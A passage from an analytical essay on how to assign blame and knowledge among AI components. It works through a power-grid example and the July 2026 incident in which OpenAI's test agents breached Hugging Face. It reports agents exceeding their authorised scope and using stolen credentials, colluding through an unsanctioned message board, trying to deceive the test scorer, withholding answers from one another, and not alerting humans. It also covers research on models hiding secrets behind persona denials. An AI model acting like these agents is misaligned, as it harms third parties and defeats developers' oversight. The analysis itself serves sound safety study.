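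They divide the total among the members using the *Shapley value*, which gives each member the average amount it adds to the group's blame across all the orders in which the members could join. They show that only this division meets three requirements: the shares add up to the total, the shares don't depend on the members' names, and a member who contributes more to every group's blame never gets a smaller share. In the table, the group consists of the planner and the retrieval step in version B, and the total of 0.8 is chosen for illustration.

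| What would have prevented the overload | Retrieval step's share | Planner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only a warning from the retrieval step | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either a warning from the retrieval step or a question from the planner | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A warning from the retrieval step together with a check by the planner | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two cases get the same shares, even though either component could have stopped the accident alone in one case and neither could in the other, which is a difference that matters to a developer. Some philosophers also doubt that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern mention Cooper, who argued in 1968 that blame sometimes belongs to a collective, as the flavour of a stew belongs to the mixture and not to any one ingredient.

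The shares in the table are based on the retrieval step's beliefs. The planner had no sign of a lower limit, so its share would be close to zero if it were based on the planner's own beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern accept either an individual's beliefs or what society thinks a reasonable agent should believe, but they write that it is "certainly not clear" what a group's beliefs would be. Their method therefore cannot settle whose knowledge counts, because using it requires first choosing whose beliefs to apply.

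### The duty to warn

*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) directly addresses the case of a party that knew how someone else could have prevented harm. Its example is the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. Less than two months earlier, Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychiatrist at his university's clinic that he intended to murder her. The psychiatrist told the campus police. Her parents could have taken her away for a time, but they did not know when the danger would be greatest. They sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include warning them.

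Naumov and Tao's earlier paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2019), defined a group as blameworthy for an outcome whenever the group had a strategy to prevent it. By that definition, Tarasoff's parents were blameworthy, since a holiday in the right month would have saved her. The newer definition adds a knowledge condition. A group *C* is blameworthy for not warning a group *D* about an outcome if the outcome happened and *D* had a course of action that would have prevented it in every situation that *C* could not tell apart from the actual one. Only what *C* knew before anyone acted counts.

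This applies to version B with one change. Suppose two lines serve the district, maintenance has restricted one of them to 60 MW, and the subagent has to send the full 80 MW along one or the other. Only the retrieval step knows that the restriction is on line 1.

| Restricted line | Subagent uses line 1 | Subagent uses line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 (actual) | Overload | Safe |
| Line 2 | Safe | Overload |

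The subagent cannot tell which row it is in, and neither choice is safe in both rows. The retrieval step can tell, so it knows how the subagent could prevent the overload. If the subagent uses line 1, then under the definition the retrieval step is at fault for not warning it, and the subagent is not at fault.

The original version B, with only one line, shows a weakness in the definition. The subagent also knew how to prevent the overload, because sending no power would have been safe whatever the limit was. It is therefore also to blame under the definition, even in version D, where no component knew the limit. Leaving a district without power is a poor way to avoid a small risk, but this definition ignores costs and probabilities, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's takes into account.

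The definition also uses distributed knowledge. Suppose the maintenance notice restricts "the river line" and only the planner has the map that identifies this as line 1. The planner and the component with the notice together knew which line was safe, so the pair is to blame under the definition, although neither could have given a useful warning alone. Naumov and Tao suggest several ways to confine blame to the smallest group that knew. These would exclude bystanders but not this pair, because neither member knew without the other. It is therefore safer, for failures to warn, to require that at least one component knew enough to give the warning.

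### A component that cannot warn

A plain search index has no choice about whether to warn anyone, because it always returns the same passages for the same query and documents. It knows everything that follows from its records under Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge. It would therefore be to blame under Naumov and Tao's definition, which does not require that the knowing party could send a message. It is not to blame under the other two accounts, because it had no alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly hold that nobody intends an action that was the only one possible, such as an epileptic seizure.

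A component that could not have warned anyone is not at fault for staying silent, however much it knew. This includes a language model when software discards all of its output except a document title. A component is to blame for silence only if it knew how another component could prevent the harm and could have produced output that would probably have led that component to do so.

### A warning that the planner ignores

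Suppose the survey subagent tells the planner that the limit is 60 MW, and the planner orders 80 MW anyway. The planner has both numbers, so this becomes a case of version A. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the survey subagent is also to blame, because the definition depends on what the subagent knew, not on whether it shared that knowledge. They treat the Tarasoff case similarly. The psychiatrist did report the threat, but they count the university as a single party that knew how the parents could have saved their daughter.

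Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the survey subagent's degree of blame is close to zero, which is a more sensible result. The subagent took the option that it expected to reduce the risk, and repeating the warning would probably have changed little. Its degree of blame would be higher if it could also have blocked the transmission.

The same reasoning excuses a subagent that stays silent because it has good reason to expect the planner to ignore it. If ten subagents see the danger and all expect this, each is in the position of a fisherman on the lake, and nobody warns the planner. Individual blame cannot explain that failure. The group could easily have acted differently as long as the developer could make the planner respond to warnings, so the most useful change is to the planner or its rules.

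### Clues that called for a question

A dispatch subagent that does not know the limit may still have some evidence of it. Suppose the planner forwarded the survey subagent's report, "line in service, some maintenance", and the dispatch subagent sent 80 MW without asking what the maintenance involved. If it put the chance of a lower limit at 1%, its degree of blame, judged by its own beliefs, is about 0.01. If a reasonable estimate was 30%, and asking would have taken almost no effort and removed the risk, its degree of blame judged by that estimate is about 0.3.

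Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the second calculation. They describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read a warning he had been sent. They judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read it. Someone has to set the corresponding standard for an AI component. A developer could ask fresh instances of the same model, given the same context, whether "some maintenance" might mean a lower limit. If the answer is usually yes, the subagent could have noticed the problem but did not.

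This would still be a mistake under the knowledge criterion, at least in the ordinary sense of "knew", because the subagent did not know the limit. But it differs from the mistake in version D, where nothing prompted the subagent to ask. Better data would have prevented both mistakes. Training the subagent to ask would help only where there is a clue and some component that can answer.

### Fault in components that cannot bear blame

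These definitions apply to a component only if it had more than one possible output and some expectation of what each would lead to. Planners and subagents built on language models generally qualify, as does a retrieval step that uses a language model to decide what to report. A search index does not qualify, and neither does a shield that compares two numbers, because it can allow or block a load but has no expectation about what happens next. Friedenberg and Halpern write that their notion of blame matches at best one of the ways people use the word. It does not imply that a language model deserves punishment.

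For an index or a shield, fault can only mean a defect, either in the component or in how the developer connected it to the rest. The distinction matters in the case of Hardy's compiler, because inspecting the original code would have revealed no error. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole systems. It argues that making each agent behave well is not enough, and that developers should build in agreement between agents, tracking of uncertainty and protection against attack. None of the ten kinds of application it reviewed had protection against attack. It is a position paper, more useful for deciding what to build than for deciding which component was at fault after an accident.

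Defects in simple components are also easier to trace. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how complete a record different kinds of system can keep of their decisions. It concludes that systems with fixed rules can fully supply five of the six types of record an investigator needs, whereas systems of AI agents that delegate to one another can fully supply none. The comparison rests on analysis rather than tests on real accidents. If it is right, an investigator could quickly find out why a search index left out the maintenance notice, but would find it much harder to explain why a language model read the notice but did not mention it.

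## Who knew what when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part, coordinating through a channel that OpenAI had not meant to give them. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) asked whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted away from its values.

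Each agent had its own task, and none was in charge of the others when the test began, whereas that question assumes a planner with subagents under it, as in the grid example. The knowledge was spread among equals, who shared a good deal of it.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Most of the evidence about what the agents knew comes from that reasoning. AI tools did most of the reading and sometimes made errors.

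### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

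OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On July 8, some of them noticed that they all used the same internal software library and began using it as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

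These figures count agents that took part, whether or not they knew they were doing harm. The 700 includes agents that did clearly preparatory work, such as looking for leaked Hugging Face login details. An agent that searched for a password and one that used it to read private data both count, but they may have known quite different things.

### What the agents recognised

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents knew the attack was outside the scope of their task. To check this, they had an AI model examine between 10 and 30 transcripts, chosen at random from about 285. The agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate part of the test. They give no count, so the evidence shows that this recognition was common, but not that all 700 participants shared it.

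One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The second remark is better evidence of what the agent knew than a probe could provide, because the agent raised the objection while deciding what to do and then gave its reasons for overriding it.

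An agent can know that an action is out of scope without knowing that it is harmful, since breaking the rules of a test need not hurt anyone. But when an agent used someone else's login details to read a company's private data, the unauthorised access was itself the harm, so the agent needed no further information from the others to know what it was doing.

At least one agent refused to take part after coming across another agent's work on Hugging Face. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning, it judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first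 agent obeyed.

These cases are rare, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did. But they show that an agent could recognise the harm from the information it had and act on it, so they count against treating the other agents' behaviour as a mistake caused by missing information. Better data about Hugging Face would not have helped with the agents that already knew they had no permission to be there.

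None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user." These agents did not look for a way to warn anyone, though having none would have excused their silence. Some used the message board instead, and one asked the other agents for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

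On July 29, Fortune (2026) ran a section headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It cited OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both remarks are about intention. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, an agent did not intend the harm if it would have done the same when the intrusion hurt nobody, but it could still have known about the harm. The transcripts published a month later support the claim about intention and contradict the heading.

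### Why they joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack. All 100 joined on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most new agents joined. An agent could have several reasons. The *scorer* in the table is the automated system that marks the test.

| Reason detected in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
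| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so small differences in the table mean little. The model also classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts as the main reason for about 30%. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes agents looking for solutions. The disagreement matters for preventing a repetition, but it matters little for whether the agents knew they were doing harm, because they had no permission to break into Hugging Face for either purpose.

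Some agents mistakenly thought that part of the scorer, or the software they were supposed to attack, might be running on Hugging Face's systems. An agent that believed this could have seen the intrusion as closer to its assigned task than it was. But the instructions allowed agents to break in only through one specified flaw, so even this belief would not have given it permission.

### Requests that could pass for instructions

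About ten hours after the main board started, an agent arrived with a much larger budget than most and soon became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

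The case only partly resembles version A of the grid example, in which the planner knowingly gave the harmful order. Most of the coordinator's assignments concerned ways to deceive the scorer, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The coordinator did send some assignments for the attack. In one, it asked other agents to search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the test, while acknowledging that there probably wasn't one. The agents that received such requests could often see that the target was outside the test, so they were not innocent agents like the subagent in version A.

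However, the agents may have misunderstood who had the authority to give orders. Wijk and colleagues write that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. A researcher they spoke to pointed out that OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate in some settings, though this was outside the remit of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. According to OpenAI's report, the training taught models to use an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents also learned to use improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this.

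An agent that mistakes another agent's request for an order may know that it is doing harm but believe that its developer wants it to. The knowledge criterion does not clearly cover this case, because it leaves open whether the system must also know what the developer intended. An agent that sincerely believed it had OpenAI's authority was misaligned if knowing about the harm is enough, but merely mistaken if it also had to know what OpenAI intended.

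Some evidence counts against a general excuse of this kind. One agent reasoned that the board was risky because its task did not tell the agents to help each other. Another agent, when pressed to give up its own chance of success for an experiment, wrote, "We should obey collective," deferring to the other agents rather than to OpenAI. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table showed an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining, so the question of orders may not arise for most of them.

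OpenAI's findings about training are also relevant to whether the agents were misaligned. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task and serious unauthorised communication between agents both increased sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Because those tendencies came from training, they count as intrinsic reasons under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether or not any agent knew where they came from.

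### A false belief and an answer to avoid

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag another way, a check OpenAI had not set up.

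The agents' attempts to get around this imaginary obstacle led to the attack on Hugging Face. Because the belief was false, it was not knowledge by Halpern and Moses's definition, however many agents shared it. No agent appears to have had the missing fact, so they could not have corrected the belief by pooling what they knew, as the planner and retrieval step could have done in version C. This part of the incident is therefore closer to version D. But the agents were wrong only about what the attack would gain them, and that mistake did not stop them from knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

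The same belief led some agents to control what others learned. They called an agent "poisoned" once the calculated flag appeared in its transcript, because they assumed the scorer would find it there. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, and many reasoned that they should not look either.

A newcomer that followed this advice did not know its flag, although other agents on the board could have calculated it. This resembles what Devlin called a fraudulent division, in which one person keeps another ignorant so that the other can make a false statement without lying. But a newcomer that understood the warning knew that the answer existed and why it should not look. Courts applying the False Claims Act would call this deliberate ignorance, and the newcomer's own knowledge is enough to establish it. If a newcomer obeyed without understanding the reason,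 any plan to deceive the scorer belonged to the agent that warned it.

### The agent that started the board

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same software library, and left a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. According to Wijk and colleagues, the founder apparently thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not fully realize that its message had inspired them.

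It was partly right. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, which the founder didn't know about. But the agents on the main board had mostly followed the founder's example. The founder probably had enough information to work this out, since it had written the first message and seen the replies arrive.

Even if the board's founder had understood its role, it would not have known that the board would lead to an attack three days later. It was only asking for help with a task, and no agent yet had access to Hugging Face. Its first message helped cause the harm, but if only its own knowledge counts, the founder did not contribute knowingly.

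Later, on July 9, the founder discovered a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. Wijk and colleagues believe that this request started the search that led to the attack. The founder could not have foreseen how far the others would go, but it knew it was asking for access it did not have. An investigator therefore has to judge its two messages separately, by what it knew when it sent each one.

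### What OpenAI knew before the restart

The same questions apply to OpenAI, because people there had seen earlier signs of this behaviour. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the software library as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

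Late on July 4, the agents used the library so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found evidence that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. A fresh copy replaced it on July 6, erasing the old messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the following evening agents had built a new board.

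According to OpenAI's report, when the company made these repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the communication was. They were in a similar position to the dispatch subagent, because other people in the same organisation had the relevant fact and it did not reach them.

The legal approaches to divided knowledge treat this differently. If a court adds up what employees know, as the First Circuit did, OpenAI knew before the restart that its agents could form a message board and had recently taken control of a shared system. Under a rule like the one in *Meridian*, a court would look for the person with authority to restart the tests, but OpenAI's report does not name that person or set out everything they knew. A court following the D.C. Circuit would ask why the June finding did not reach the people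 who needed it, and whether anyone had been reckless.

None of these approaches shows that OpenAI knew an attack on Hugging Face would follow. The company had closed the routes it had found, and the agents then discovered others. But the people who approved the restart could have seen that there was a risk without foreseeing the particular victim, because agents had just taken control of a system they were supposed to use only for installing software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier incidents as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

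OpenAI's ignorance after the restart resulted partly from what it had chosen to monitor. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the agents' chains of thought contained the evidence in time, but nothing was reading them. Jennifer Lackey would compare this to the unopened letter on a desk, because OpenAI was in a position to know but did not. It connected its agents with the attack only on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

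This account of what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine the company's investigation process or safeguards, so their report does not confirm the account.

The developer's knowledge could matter in court, though it does not decide whether the agents were misaligned. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins says that the crime is to "knowingly hack a website" and that the law on hacking by AI remains unclear. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face, and the agents are not legal persons. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge might therefore find nobody to charge, even though the transcripts contain ample evidence that the agents knew about the attack.

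### When the target may not be real

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also breached real organisations during evaluations. In such cases, the decisive fact is instead whether the model believed its target was real. Cybersecurity tests often use imitation companies and networks, and a model that attacks one of these as instructed harms nobody.

Suppose a developer tells an agent that every system it can reach is part of a simulation, but a set-up error connects it to a real company. If nothing the agent sees contradicts the instructions, the harm depends on a fact outside the system, like the funeral in Shah and colleagues' example. The breach is then the agent's mistake, and the developer is responsible for the set-up error.

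If the agent works out that the company is real and continues, its own knowledge is enough to make the breach a case of misalignment. It is harder to judge an agent that sees clues, such as the names of real customers, but assumes they were invented to look realistic. Like the dispatch subagent that read "some maintenance", it may be at fault for not checking, but it did not knowingly harm anyone in the ordinary sense. Under Shah and colleagues' expansive notion of knowledge, it might still count as knowing if its network represented the company as real.

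These distinctions depend on what one model had in its context, so they do not require any claim about a group. A group would matter only if one agent had discovered that the target was real and failed to tell another agent, which was still attacking it.

This excuse is much weaker for the agents in the Hugging Face attack. They treated the company as a real outside organisation, and one described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact".

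### What only the group could know

The agents that recognised they had no permission and broke into Hugging Face anyway count as misaligned under any theory of group knowledge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the models' actions misaligned, by which it means that the actions departed from the goals of the models' assigned tasks. This definition is closer to the one in Google DeepMind's public announcement than to the knowledge criterion, but these agents count as misaligned under it too.

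It is harder to say who knew the full extent of the harm. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They divided the work into "lanes", and an agent in one lane might know little about the others. One run never entered the affected machines and only read results that other agents had already copied out of Hugging Face. Even the leading coordinators may not have known everything the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven of these coordinators, and all had stopped running by early on July 12, before the attack ended.

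An investigator who combined all the transcripts could work out most of the damage, so the agents had something close to distributed knowledge of it. Version C showed that this alone is a weak reason to say the group knew. But unlike the components in version C, these agents had a shared board where they posted discoveries, replied to them and assigned work, and they changed their plans as a result. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it on the board, hundreds moved to the new project within hours. On Hiller and Randall's account, or Povich's, this is much better evidence of group knowledge, because the shared information guided what the group did.

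Even so, the board shows only that the group used information about how to get in and what it had found there, not that it ever put together an estimate of the total harm. Lackey would also require a significant share of the agents responsible for the group's views to have believed such an estimate. Showing that the group knowingly caused all the damage therefore takes more evidence than showing that particular agents knowingly caused parts of it.

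The board also let the group learn from experiments that finished after the agents that set them up had stopped. Some agents near the end of their budgets designed experiments to send information about the scorer to the board after they had submitted their work. One reasoned that it would no longer be running to see the result, but that the evidence would help its peers. At least one such experiment succeeded. The agent that ran it knew what it was trying to find out but never learned the answer, which later agents used.

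## Can a model know something that the persona it plays does not?

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. In version E of the grid example, by contrast, the subagent plays a control-room assistant who has seen only the day's schedule. It tells an operator that it has no information about a lower limit and sends 80 MW, although a probe recovers the 60 MW limit from its activations.

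A character would give that answer whether it had never heard of the limit or was concealing it. "The subagent" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the trained weights, this one run of them, or the character in the prompt, and these might have different information.

### One network, many characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe Anthropic researchers' working picture of where personas come from. A developer first trains a network to predict how existing documents continue. Many documents contain people, such as politicians giving speeches, strangers arguing on forums and characters in novels, and predicting what they will say next requires some model of what each of them wants and believes. The developer then trains the network further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. On this picture, the second stage mostly refines one of the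 many characters that the network can already produce. The researchers call this character the Assistant and compare the network to an author.

Their example is a story that the network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write before its second stage of training. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. David's ambition is in the network's context the whole time, but the network has to let it shape only what David does, because Linda doesn't know about it.

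*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same distinction between a *simulator*, which is the network together with the software that samples text from it, and the *simulacra*, which are the characters it generates. The simulator is far more powerful than any simulacrum in that all simulacra depend on it, but much weaker in that a simulacrum can at least play the part of a full agent.

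The network appears to represent the fact that Linda lacks, because David acts on it. But a character can also be ignorant because the network is. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the error. The digits might also be a coded message to the reader rather than an attempt to portray the character. The dialogue looks the same in all these cases. When an AI assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the network can't count them either.

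Personas also claim knowledge that no part of the system has. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. A persona's claims about what it does or doesn't know are therefore weak evidence of what the network knows.

### Alice, Bob and the right answer

In an early experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to play one reliable character and one unreliable one. They used eight models, all small by today's standards, and 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained a separate version of each model on each set, for 96 models in all. Training rewarded correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example,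 Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 20 + 30 = 50 and accepts 20 + 30 = 60.

They then trained probes on the activations from Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. The best method closed 89% of the gap between Bob's reliability and Alice's. The probes would have failed if the network lost the right answer whenever it played Bob.

A stricter test used harder questions than any the probes were trained on. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53, and one that read the truth directly in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

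For version E, it matters whether the network needs the right answer to produce Bob's wrong one. In addition, it has to work out the true sum, or something equivalent, to make his mistake. But when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers yes if it lies east of the prime meridian, a rule that doesn't require the city's latitude. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on the hard hemisphere questions, compared with 81% for addition. So the networks represented the right answer even when Bob's rule didn't require it. This is good evidence that a network can represent the truth while its character gets the answer wrong, though that representation may play no part in producing the character's answer.

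In the later layers, closer to the output, the probes sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead of what was true. Alice's questions cannot distinguish the two, because her answers are true. The results also depended on the wording of the prompts. On one model, Mistral 7B, the two best methods each recovered 87% of the gap when all the prompts had the same style. When the researchers varied the style, one fell to 83% and the other to 71%, and a method that needed no labelled answers fell from 67% to about zero.

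The results also don't show what sort of character Bob is. He might be confused or a liar, since the training rewarded his answers without specifying his motives.

### Secrets that the assistant denies

A character who uses a fact and then denies having it is easier to interpret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model built to do this.

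| Model | The secret | Where it comes from | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Training on hints that never contain the word | It gives hints about the word |
| Side constraint | An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The prompt, in an encoded form | It follows the instruction |
| User gender | That the user is female, or male | Training on answers that suit only one gender | It fits its advice to that gender |

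Cywiński and colleagues tested whether the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that depended on those secrets. These models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in a prompt. Yet when a user asked the gender model directly, it replied, "I have no information about your gender and cannot determine it from our conversation."

A second, smaller model then played auditor and tried to guess each secret. The methods that helped it most did not require access to the network's activations. In a *prefill*, the researchers write the opening of the assistant's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the audited model finish the sentence. Another method has the audited model write the user's next line instead of the assistant's. Cywiński and colleagues took that idea from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and others, 2025), which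 suggested that training a model to keep a secret may mainly affect the assistant character. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and gender models, whereas random guessing would have been right half the time for the gender model.

These results are about as close as an experiment has come to showing that a denial can belong to the persona and not to the network. The same weights produce a fact when generating the user's lines but not when generating the assistant's. The secret word was harder to elicit from the Taboo models because their training had strongly suppressed the word itself, though asking for it in another language helped noticeably.

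Methods that read the activations also helped the auditor, but less. One of them, the *logit lens*, shows which words are already likely at an intermediate layer of the network. Another breaks the activations down into features that people can interpret. Cywiński and colleagues have a good explanation for the weaker results, which is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret was present in the activations during only some of the refusals. A probe that finds nothing during a denial therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the fact. The denial also may not involve suppressing anything, because the model may just be giving the response it has learned for that kind of question.

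The methods can also find too much. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made the internal methods look unrealistically good, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Even then, one method sometimes turned up words for both genders.

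Some of these secrets may not count as knowledge. The gender model was trained to treat every user as a woman. It has no evidence about the person typing, and what it "knows" is false when that person is a man. The limit in version E, by contrast, is a true fact about a particular line. All three models also came from a single, deliberate round of training, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that a secret that emerged during ordinary development might be spread more widely through a network and be harder to extract.

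### Lacking a fact and hiding one

Linda does not know that David has an interest in the job, whereas the gender model's assistant is hiding something it knows. We can see this difference in how they act, apart from what they say about the fact in question. Linda asks David for the reference exactly as she would if he had no interest in the job. The assistant denies having any idea of the user's gender, but its advice depends on the user's supposed gender.

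The same comparison applies to the control-room assistant in version E. If it kept every load just under 60 MW, evening after evening, while telling the operator that it had no information about a lower limit, it would be using the limit and hiding it. If it followed the schedule, it would be behaving like someone who never saw the notice. Version E contains only one action, the order for 80 MW. That order fits a character who doesn't know the limit, but it also fits one who knows it and either doesn't care about the line or wants it to burn. The prompt favours the first interpretation because it describes an assistant who has seen only the schedule.

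Some false denials fit neither description. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, and called it correct in the next line. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and one who is helpful and knows the answer. They liken this to an actor with contradictory stage directions. A subagent prompted both to be an expert on the grid and to know only the schedule could contradict itself in a similar way.

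Developers have some control over which kind of character they get. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that must not disclose its instructions. Its developer could train it to say something like "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is untrue, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. The second reply would also be better in the power grid case, because an operator who hears that the subagent can't discuss line limits at least learns that there is something to ask about, and can look for the maintenance notice elsewhere.

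### When is an internal state a belief?

So far, "the network represents the limit" has meant only that someone can read the limit from its activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require more than this before they call such a state a belief. An economist can infer what people believe from the bets they accept. A language model cannot collect winnings and may have no preference for them, so Herrmann and Levinstein examine the network's internal states instead. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

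*Accuracy* requires that the state be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This is a weak test by itself, because many other properties correlate with truth. A probe trained on settled facts might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had classified simple statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. On statements containing "not", the probes' accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%.

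*Coherence* requires the state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. If a probe reads "the line's limit is 60 MW" as true, it should also read "the line may carry no more than 60 MW" as true, and it should not read "the line's limit is 100 MW" as true. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, so that it can be trusted where nobody has checked the answers. There is some evidence that current networks fall short of this. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which networks seemed to encode truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities.

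The last condition, *use*, requires the network to rely on the state as one relies on a belief when it produces an answer. Researchers can test this by altering the state and observing the output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If someone edits the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to register as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state.

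Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' objection that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts text. They think this confuses the goal of a process with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce. A network could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein are also open to finding that no state in any network meets the four conditions, in which case they would see little use in talking about networks' beliefs.

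### Weights, instance or persona

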